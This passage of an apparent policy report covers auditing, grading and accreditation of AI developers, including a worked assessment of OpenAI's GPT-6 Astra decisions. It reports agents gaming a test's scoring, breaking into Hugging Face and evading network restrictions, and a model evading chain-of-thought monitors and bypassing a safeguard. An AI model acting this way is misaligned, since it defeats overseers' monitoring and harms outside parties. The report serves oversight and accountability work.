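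Brundage and colleagues list insurers, large business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry as alternatives to having the audited company pay. They see insurers as natural candidates because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This is plausible for ordinary accidents, but less so for catastrophes, because an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy. A levy would suit catastrophic risks better. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, since there is little evidence on which works best, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

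Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs access to its next model, and may soften a report to keep that access. Many experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. The access problem is harder to solve without a law that guarantees access.

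Auditors also need oversight. After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on whether auditors remain independent of the AI industry.

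An oversight body could repeat a random sample of audits. For example, it might take the file on the safety board's review, interview the same people and check whether it agrees with the auditor's conclusion. An auditor that had approved the review without speaking to the testers would then risk losing its accreditation, which should matter more to it than losing one client.

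## Turning findings into a grade or an accreditation decision

An auditor may report dozens of findings about a company, some good and some bad. Customers and regulators want a short answer, so someone has to combine the findings, and the rule they choose can determine which of two companies looks safer.

### Three rules for combining findings

An assessor can turn findings into a grade by using a weighted average like SaferAI's, in which more important norms count for more. Another option is a minimum rule, under which a company must reach a set score on every norm, and the assessor then grades whatever it does beyond that. A third is expert judgement, in which reviewers read the evidence and choose a grade without fixed weights.

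Suppose an assessor scores two invented developers, Northgate and Larkfield, out of 100 on each of five equally weighted norms and sets a minimum of 50 on each.

| Norm | Northgate | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | 95 | 65 |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 30 | 65 |
| Reporting incidents | 90 | 60 |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 90 | 70 |
| Following its own safety framework | 95 | 65 |
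| **Average** | **80** | **65** |
| **At least 50 on every norm?** | **No** | **Yes** |

Northgate wins by 15 points on the average but fails under the minimum rule. Adjusting the weights would not easily fix this. If protection from theft has weight $w$ and the other four norms share the rest equally, the companies tie when:

$$92.5(1-w) + 30w = 65 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = 0.44$$

Protection from theft would therefore need more than 44 per cent of the total weight before Larkfield came first.

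The minimum rule gives the better answer here, because Northgate's excellent incident reports will not help once a thief has its model. Averages make more sense when strength in one area compensates for weakness in another, as when thorough outside testing can find dangers that a company's own testers missed.

Averages used in practice can also hide large gaps. Under the SaferAI weights in a scoring sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company that never looked for unknown dangers would lose only 5 points out of 100.

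The main drawback of the minimum rule is that one mistake by the assessor can fail a good company. If a company meets eight norms and the assessor has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing it on each, its chance of failing at least one is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about 34 per cent. A second assessor should therefore check every failing score before publication.

Experts can notice things that a formula misses, such as Northgate keeping its most dangerous model on a separate, better protected server. But one reviewer may care most about theft and another about testing, so the average of their grades may be one that neither would give.

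An assessor can combine all three rules in one scheme. Baseline norms need a minimum, progress towards aspirational goals can go into an average, and experts can judge how well a company handled its disputed decisions.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades for AI developers combine expert judgement and averaging. The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed.

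Seven outside reviewers, mostly academics, then graded the companies. Each reviewer covered the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall score |
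|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
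| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Only the top three companies would pass a rule requiring at least a D in every domain, and none would pass if the minimum were a C-.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades themselves. The Future of Life Institute asked reviewers to apply absolute standards, and some of them are severe critics of the industry. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", according to the institute. A more lenient panel might have given Anthropic a B on the same evidence and still ranked it first.

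Small differences in score mean very little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C after December 2025, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. Z.ai scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could close that gap by changing a single grade from a D to a D+, since $0.3 \div (5 \times 6) = 0.01$.

Larger changes are also hard to interpret. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, xAI scored 1.17 and DeepSeek 1.02, and both have since lost about half a point. But the institute has also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, a new reviewer has joined the panel, and xAI didn't return the survey, though it had for earlier editions. These changes, rather than worse conduct, may explain some of the fall.

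No later edition seems to have appeared. On 2 December 2026, a year after the winter edition came out, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition.

### How much outcomes count

The Future of Life Institute describes only one domain, Current Harms, as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", so outcomes account for about one sixth of the overall grade. This share is uncertain because Current Harms also covers some policies, such as those on military use, and the governance domain includes how companies have actually treated whistleblowers.

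A rough way to see what a purely procedural ranking would look like is to average the published letter grades in the other five domains. The sums below follow the order of the table, leaving out Current Harms:

$$\text{xAI} = \frac{0.7 + 1.0 + 0 + 0 + 1.0}{5} = 0.54$$

$$\text{Alibaba Cloud} = \frac{0 + 0.7 + 0 + 0.7 + 1.0}{5} = 0.48$$

$$\text{Z.ai} = \frac{0 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0}{5} = 0.34$$

xAI rises from seventh place to fifth, and the top four stay in the same order. xAI has published a safety framework, which the two Chinese companies have not. But its F for Current Harms followed reports that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material on a large scale. An assessor who looked only at procedures would therefore rank it above two companies with much better grades for actual harms, which is a good reason to count outcomes wherever assessors can observe them.

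This recalculation is only a rough guide because the letter grades are heavily rounded. The same method applied to all six domains gives Z.ai 0.57, far below its published 0.88. Rounding to the nearest letter would allow an average of at most 0.82, so the institute must have rounded at least some domain scores down. An F could therefore mean any score from zero to just under 0.7.

If it rounded them all down, we can get better estimates from the published overall scores by multiplying each by six, subtracting the possible range for Current Harms and dividing by five. This gives 0.64 to 0.78 for xAI, 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. xAI would definitely pass both if its unrounded score for Current Harms was below about 0.3, which is plausible given how harshly reviewers criticised it. Nobody outside the institute can check, because it keeps individual grades confidential.

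### Why raters disagree

SaferAI's study of safety frameworks gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues point out that the website AI Lab Watch also gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent but gave Meta only 5.

The two raters were measuring different things. SaferAI scored only the frameworks, and Meta's had more explicit commitments than Google DeepMind's on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch scores a much wider range of company actions. Stein-Perlman (2025), who runs the site, gave Google DeepMind 26 per cent and Meta zero for planning, which covers preparation for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon. A company that does a lot of safety work but writes a vague framework will do better on AI Lab Watch than in SaferAI's ratings. The one-point difference in SaferAI's scores is also too small to mean much.

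Raters can disagree even when they use the same indicators. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators for the Safety Frameworks domain but reached different results from SaferAI, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the reviewers' judgement.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman launched a new version of his scorecard but admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 100 or 37 per cent would mean. SaferAI does define what each score means on each criterion, but its totals don't correspond to any amount of risk, so a company with 40 per cent isn't twice as safe as one with 20.

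Grading a developer only on how its models behave still requires deciding which models and tests matter most. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether common tricks can get around refusals. The start-up Gray Swan instead tracks 17 benchmarks, many of them about AI agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes in 62.8 per cent of tests designed to encourage cheating. Yet two other Google models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, which worked on them less than 3 per cent of the time.

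### The 2024 grading rubric

Some researchers have advised against single grades altogether. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria:

- Effectiveness: whether there is good reason to think the framework would keep risks acceptable (credibility), and whether it allows for mistakes and surprises (robustness).
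- Adherence: whether the company can do what it promises (feasibility), whether staff have reasons to comply (compliance), and whether they have the resources and independence they need (empowerment).
- Assurance: whether outsiders can understand the commitments (transparency), and whether independent people check them (external scrutiny).

SaferAI's criteria are more specific than the rubric's, so a company can tell more easily what it needs to change. But SaferAI mostly checks whether a framework describes a process, while the rubric also has graders judge whether the process would work. That question is more important, though graders need more expertise to answer it and will disagree more often.

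Alaga and colleagues warn that a framework graded F on both credibility and robustness would not deserve praise, even if it earned an A on the other five criteria. If an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, that framework's simple average would be $(5 \times 4) \div 7 = 2.86$, higher than any company's overall score in the Summer 2026 index.

If graders do want a single score, one suggestion in the rubric is to multiply the three category scores together:

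$$(w_1 \times \text{Effectiveness}) \times (w_2 \times \text{Adherence}) \times (w_3 \times \text{Assurance})$$

A framework that scored zero for effectiveness would then score zero overall. But the weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's score by the same number, $w_1 w_2 w_3$. To make one category count for more, graders would have to raise its score to a higher power.

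The rubric also describes three ways to collect the grades. A survey takes the fewest resources and would ideally include more than 20 independent experts. The Future of Life Institute uses a similar method with only seven. In a Delphi study, experts grade the frameworks, read each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them at a workshop and then revise their grades. This can clear up misunderstandings, although participants may defer to famous colleagues. In an audit, auditors apply the rubric with access to staff and confidential documents, which would help most with questions such as whether the safety team has enough resources.

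Alaga and colleagues suggest reporting how much the reviewers disagreed, as well as their average grade. The institute could do this without naming anyone. Currently, readers can't tell whether a C means every reviewer gave a C, or half gave an A and half an F.

### Whether grades reward publicity

Raters without inside access depend on what companies choose to reveal, so a company could improve its grade by publishing more without becoming safer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice. For example, it couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose this.

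Some of its indicators directly reward publicity, such as whether the company completed the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could sign that statement and still test its models badly.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* states that it measures only disclosure. In every domain of the 2025 edition, the five developers that released their model weights outscored the eight that didn't. The scores show which companies share information, but they reveal little about safety, since people who download a model's weights can often remove its safeguards.

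Disclosure can also lower a company's marks. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute criticised it for this. Companies that said nothing avoided this criticism, even though some may have done worse.

A rater can reduce both problems by scoring disclosure separately from conduct and treating undisclosed facts as unknown. Suppose a company has met six of ten norms and broken one, and the rater can't find out whether it met the other three. Its conduct score is then between 60 and 90 per cent. If it later proves that it met two of the three and admits to breaking the third, its score becomes 80 per cent. Disclosure alone can't raise the top of the range, and ranking companies by the bottom gives them a reason to provide evidence.

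Companies in different countries also have different reasons to publish. American developers make many voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers tend to follow government standards and draft rules. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer, but they still had to decide whether complying with a government standard was as good as publishing a detailed framework.

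### Accreditation decisions

An accreditor has to decide whether an organisation keeps its status. Accreditors of hospitals, colleges and animal laboratories use different names for their decisions, but most of these decisions fit into four categories. The last column of the table gives a suggested equivalent for AI developers.

| Decision | Usual reason | What it triggers in older fields | Possible equivalent for AI |
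|---|---|---|---|
| Full accreditation | The organisation meets the standards, perhaps with minor faults | A fixed term, often about three years for hospitals and animal laboratories | A shorter term, which ends early if the company releases a much more capable model |
| Conditional accreditation | It has specific faults that it can fix | A deadline, a plan and often a follow-up visit | The company must fix the fault before its next major release |
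| Probation | The faults are serious or repeated | Closer supervision and the threat of withdrawal | The accreditor announces the probation and observes every release decision |
| Withdrawal | The faults continue or put people in immediate danger | Loss of the status and of whatever depends on it | The accreditor tells customers, insurers and regulators why |

The effect of losing accreditation depends on who relies on it. An American college that loses accreditation usually loses access to federal student grants and loans, which may force it to close. A hospital that loses private accreditation can still receive money from Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people, if government inspectors find that it meets federal conditions. A private animal laboratory can often continue its work, because AAALAC's accreditation is voluntary. Accreditation of AI developers would also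 be voluntary at first, so losing it would have little effect unless large customers or insurers required accreditation.

Accreditors can be reluctant to impose very severe consequences, so the two middle categories are useful. Deadlines need to suit the industry, though. A year's probation is reasonable for a hospital, but an AI developer could release several new models in that time.

Accreditors also need a way to handle serious unresolved allegations. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) points out that Anthropic, the company at the top of the index, was also facing questions about whether the US military had used its technology in an attack on a girls' school in Iran. Its chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system. An average can't express this uncertainty. An accreditor could mark the company's status as "under investigation",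 set a date for its findings, and examine whether the company had any way to learn how its customer was using the model.

Every result should also include its evidence, the assessor's confidence and an expiry date. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warned that the index scores "are not certifications" of how safely individual models perform. The scores also went out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the scores couldn't reflect the July report that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform. By December, several of the companies were selling newer models.

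For the developer of the hacking model, an accreditor might publish this:

> The accreditor grants the company conditional accreditation until 30 June 2027, or until the company releases a more capable model. The company met seven of the eight baseline norms. It has no anonymous reporting channel and must open one by 1 March. Two assessors interviewed 14 staff and read 20 of the company's 40 release files, chosen at random. They have high confidence that the safety board reviewed every release in the sample, and moderate confidence that it saw all the test results. They did not examine models that the company uses only internally. This decision does not mean the accreditor agrees with the release.

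## A worked assessment of OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, closely resembles the hypothetical hacking model. The company says Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so it could help both attackers and defenders. Less than four weeks after the release, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. An assessor without inside access has to judge both decisions from public sources, most of which OpenAI wrote.

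### The July incident

Both decisions followed an accident during testing. In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in environments it had tried to cut off from the internet. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, did the rest. Astra wasn't involved, although another unreleased model from Astra's family gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

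OpenAI's staff had earlier chances to prevent the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test but decided not to stop the run, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, a security team took the affected system offline and closed the gaps it knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response didn't realise how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and told the public the next day.

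OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals should have led to a faster response. But some of the criticism does not depend on hindsight. On 27 June, staff knew that agents in a hacking test had found a way to move through the network. That was a good reason to pause the run, even if nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) reports that IANS's security experts also thought OpenAI had left open which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

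### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI let staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

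The investigators had good access to evidence about the agents. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment. But they couldn't query the model mainly responsible for the attack, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records because there were so many. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

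The investigation's scope is the bigger limitation for anyone assessing OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents and the test. The investigators agreed not to examine the safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later, so they couldn't evaluate the decision of 27 June. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their report provides strong evidence of the agents' actions but little information about those of OpenAI's managers.

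METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. That access would help explain the agents' behaviour, but judging OpenAI's procedures would also require alert records, meeting minutes and interviews with the people who kept the tests running.

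### The pauses, the release and the shelving

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Its framework requires safeguards at this level even during development, so the company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. OpenAI therefore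 paused without waiting for Anthropic, its closest rival, to do the same. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, starting with businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Only a small group of testers got access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

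OpenAI soon stopped training again. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had evaded a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

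On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. As of December 2026, public sources do not make clear whether training has fully resumed or whether OpenAI plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra later.

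### The release decision

The table judges the release of Astra by the minimums proposed for all developers and by OpenAI's own framework.

| Question | Finding from public sources |
|---|---|
| Minimum: publish a safety framework | Met |
| Minimum: test before release and publish results | Met, but outsiders can't tell how hard the testers tried |
| Minimum: have the promised safeguards during development | After 7 August, OpenAI paused work that lacked them; earlier protection is unclear |
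| Minimum: have the promised safeguards before release | OpenAI says it did; the institute's tests don't settle this because some safeguards were off |
| Minimum: report serious incidents promptly | Met if the clock started on 20 July, doubtful if it started earlier |
| Minimum: protect whistleblowers | Unknown |
| Goals approached | Government testing of a pre-release version, monitoring of all use involving tools, publication of some unfavourable results |
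| Who deliberated, and with what power | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group normally advises and leadership decides; who took part this time is unclear |
| Public evidence | OpenAI's statements and test results, the institute's results, and the reports on July |
| Unknown from outside | Whether anyone objected, which results the decision-makers saw, and how well the safeguards work against determined attackers |

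Whether OpenAI reported the incident on time depends on when the reporting period began. OpenAI told the public one day after linking its agents to Hugging Face. But on 5 July it had found that somebody or something had taken control of an internal system, and a 15-day limit starting then would have expired the day before the disclosure. If the period began in late May, OpenAI was more than a month late. Under a definition as narrow as New York's, it may have had no legal duty to report any of this, since nobody was hurt.

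OpenAI's new safeguards were expensive, which makes its concern more credible. The company delayed its largest training run and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. After a serious alert, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If staff follow this rule, it is a real improvement, because it reverses the default that applied on 27 June, when the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test.

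However, the monitoring relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the central tension in the release was that Astra behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests but was harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the July investigators, warned of "a race to the bottom on architectures", according to ZURB. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the weakness, but the people who approved the release should have explained why they could still rely on the monitoring.

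OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had studied the incident while improving its monitors, and the next incident may look different. Staff also received an alert in June and let the test continue.

Tests of Astra's own behaviour gave conflicting results. OpenAI built one test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, giving the model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. In the AI Security Institute's tests, Astra behaved worse than Sol. Both results could be right, because a model may learn to leave one kind of forbidden target alone and still attack another. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the discussion of limitations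 in *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". An assessor should find out whether the people who approved the release had received the same warning.

In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors raised 34 of the more serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra's flagged actions included using a login it had found to read private messages and changing a script to bypass a safeguard. Astra did clearly better than Sol on this measure, but at the same rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 such flags. An assessor can count small, frequent failures like these, so OpenAI should publish their rate in real use.

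Neither the announcement of 1 September nor the release-day overview names the people who recommended or approved the release, or mentions any objections. This evidence is not enough for an assessor to give OpenAI credit for its deliberation or to find that the deliberation was a sham. An assessor can find that after 7 August OpenAI took burdensome steps that its framework called for, and that it published some results that made its model look worse. Whether the remaining risk was acceptable is still disputed.

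### The shelving decision

There is much less evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra, and the main reason given for shelving it comes from a press report.

| Question | Finding from public sources |
|---|---|
| Minimum: publish a safety framework | Met |
| Minimum: test before release | Apparently met, since internal tests reportedly found the problem |
| Minimum: hold back a model without adequate safeguards | Met in practice, though it is unclear whether the framework required OpenAI to shelve it |
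| Minimum: report serious incidents promptly | OpenAI disclosed the 20 September incident within days |
| Minimum: protect whistleblowers | Unknown |
| Goals approached | Acting on a warning before release, and pausing other risky work |
| Who deliberated, and with what power | Unknown, except that somebody had the power to stop the release |
| Public evidence | Press reports and OpenAI's statement about the wider pause |
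| Unknown from outside | The test results, the standard applied, other motives, and what OpenAI still does with the model |

OpenAI may have had no choice under its own rules. In *Path to Astra*, it said that safeguards for a model with Astra's hacking ability must cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people. If GPT-6.1 Astra is at least as capable and can't reliably stay within its authorised scope, releasing it without some other effective protection would break that rule. OpenAI would then deserve credit for following its rules under commercial pressure, but not for doing more than they required. It may also have had other reasons, such as avoiding another scandal before an expected stock market listing.

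An assessor should compare OpenAI's reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra for leaving its authorised scope with its decision to keep Astra on the market after the institute found that Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task. The decisions may differ because GPT-6.1 Astra behaved much worse, or because of Astra's other safeguards. OpenAI may also have raised its standard during September, in which case it should have reconsidered Astra under the new standard. Running both models through the same tests would help to show which explanation is right.

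Shelving a public release also doesn't settle whether OpenAI will use the model internally. The model that did most of the damage in July was never intended for release. If OpenAI's staff can still run GPT-6.1 Astra with access to tools, much of the danger remains. The September pause should prevent this while it lasts, so an assessor needs to know who can end it and what evidence they must see first.

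### The same decisions judged by outcomes

An assessor who looked only at outcomes would fail OpenAI for what happened in July, and one who looked only at procedures would probably fail it too, because of the decision on 27 June. They would disagree about the response to the outage a week later. The security team revoked the agents' credentials, told the software's supplier about the flaw, and blocked the routes it had found. This was mostly reasonable given what the team knew, but agents still attacked Hugging Face within days. The clearer procedural failure was that the observations made in May hadn't reached the people who needed them.

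Astra's release has produced few outcomes to assess so far. The three months without a catastrophe are almost no evidence of whether OpenAI was careful or reckless, because even three years without one would barely help an assessor tell a careful developer from a reckless one.

Measured behaviour is more informative, but a verdict based on it would have changed here without OpenAI doing anything. On 3 September the company's own tests made Astra look safer than Sol, and on 28 September the institute's tests made it look more dangerous. To judge the decision fairly, an assessor needs to know when OpenAI learned of the institute's results. If it knew before the release, it should have recorded why its filters and access limits were enough. If it found out later, the results can't count against the people who approved the release, but they could still count against the company if it chose not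 to wait for the tests or refused to reconsider afterwards.

Because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can observe the attacks the model would have assisted or helped to stop. An outcome-based rater might rate OpenAI lower for this, since the only known result is a failed test. A rival that never ran the test would have no failure on its record and could release its model. If the press report is accurate, OpenAI followed a better procedure than that rival, because it looked for the problem and acted on what it found.

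### The access that would settle the unknowns

Most of the unknowns concern a few meetings and records, so an assessor could resolve them without inspecting the whole company. The last column gives an example of a finding that would count in OpenAI's favour.

| Unknown | Access needed | Favourable finding |
|---|---|---|
| Why the test continued on 27 June | The alert record and private interviews with the staff on call | They had a sound reason, given what they knew |
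| What protected Astra before 7 August | Dated test results and security logs | Strong controls were already in place when its hacking ability began to rise |
| Who approved the release, and who objected | Minutes, the papers members received, and interviews without managers present | People independent of the launch saw the worst results and answered the objections |
| When OpenAI received the institute's results | Dated correspondence with the institute | OpenAI considered them before release, or reopened the decision promptly |
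| Whether staff follow the 30-minute rule | Every serious alert since August, with times and responses | Staff paused the work whenever they couldn't rule out a real problem |
| Whether Astra's safeguards stop attackers | An outside team's attempts to get past them, and OpenAI's records of misuse | Skilled attackers failed despite having enough time and access |
| Whether employees can report dangers safely | Departure agreements and interviews with current and former staff | People who raised concerns kept their jobs and got answers |
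| Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The decision record, and results for both models on the same tests | GPT-6.1 Astra did clearly worse, or OpenAI reconsidered Astra under a stricter standard |
| Whether OpenAI still uses GPT-6.1 Astra internally | Access logs and records of computing use | Any use is limited, monitored and approved by a named person |

A moderate-assurance audit could answer most of these questions, although nobody can yet rule out hidden use of a model. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the July incident and may obtain some of the records listed in the first row. In September, OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, who could supply much of the rest if their terms let them read the minutes and publish what they find. Otherwise, an assessor will probably have to wait for the audits that Illinois requires from 2028.

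## Testing whether better procedures bring better outcomes

An assessor who obtained all of those records might give OpenAI high marks for its procedures. Those marks would matter to the public only if companies with high marks went on to do less harm than companies with low ones. Researchers have tested for a similar link in hospitals, chemical plants and factories, and the results are too mixed to assume that it exists for AI developers.

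### What would validate a scheme

Researchers can validate a scheme by showing that its scores predict results the scheme didn't measure. If an accreditor awards points for complete handwashing records, hospitals will keep better records. An independent count showing fewer infections would be much better evidence that the scheme works.

They also have to allow for selection, because organisations that join a scheme differ from those that stay out. Suppose the death rate at hospitals that join falls from 10 to 9 per cent, while the rate at other hospitals falls from 12 to 11.5. Afterwards the members' rate is 2.5 points lower, but most of that gap existed before they joined. A fairer estimate compares the changes:

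$$(9 - 10) - (11.5 - 12) = -0.5$$

The scheme's estimated effect is then half a point. Even this estimate is right only if both groups would have improved at the same pace without the scheme.

A scheme can also change what organisations report. A factory that starts studying its waste may find leaks it had never counted, so its reported pollution rises even though it pollutes no more than before. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an economics paper on American pollution-prevention plans, explains that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

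Organisations may learn to pass the test without improving anything else. The best evidence of this comes from a randomised trial of accreditation in South Africa, which involved 20 public hospitals according to *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*. Salmon and colleagues (2003) reported in *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* that hospitals in the programme raised their average compliance with its standards from 38 to 76 per cent in about two years, while the control hospitals went from 37 to 38 per cent. But of eight separate indicators of quality, only the nurses' opinion of the care clearly improved. An accreditor that looked only at compliance scores would have judged the programme a great success. With so few hospitals, though, the trial could have missed modest benefits to patients.

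### Hospital accreditation

Most of the evidence on hospitals comes from comparing accredited hospitals with unaccredited ones. The largest such study, *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018), covered 4.2 million admissions of older patients to 4,400 hospitals. Private bodies had accredited 3,337 of these hospitals, and state agencies inspected the other 1,063. Lam and colleagues compared hospitals within the same region, and adjusted for the patients' age and illnesses and for the hospital's size, location and teaching status.

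| Result | Accredited | State-inspected | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 |
| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% | Below 0.001 |
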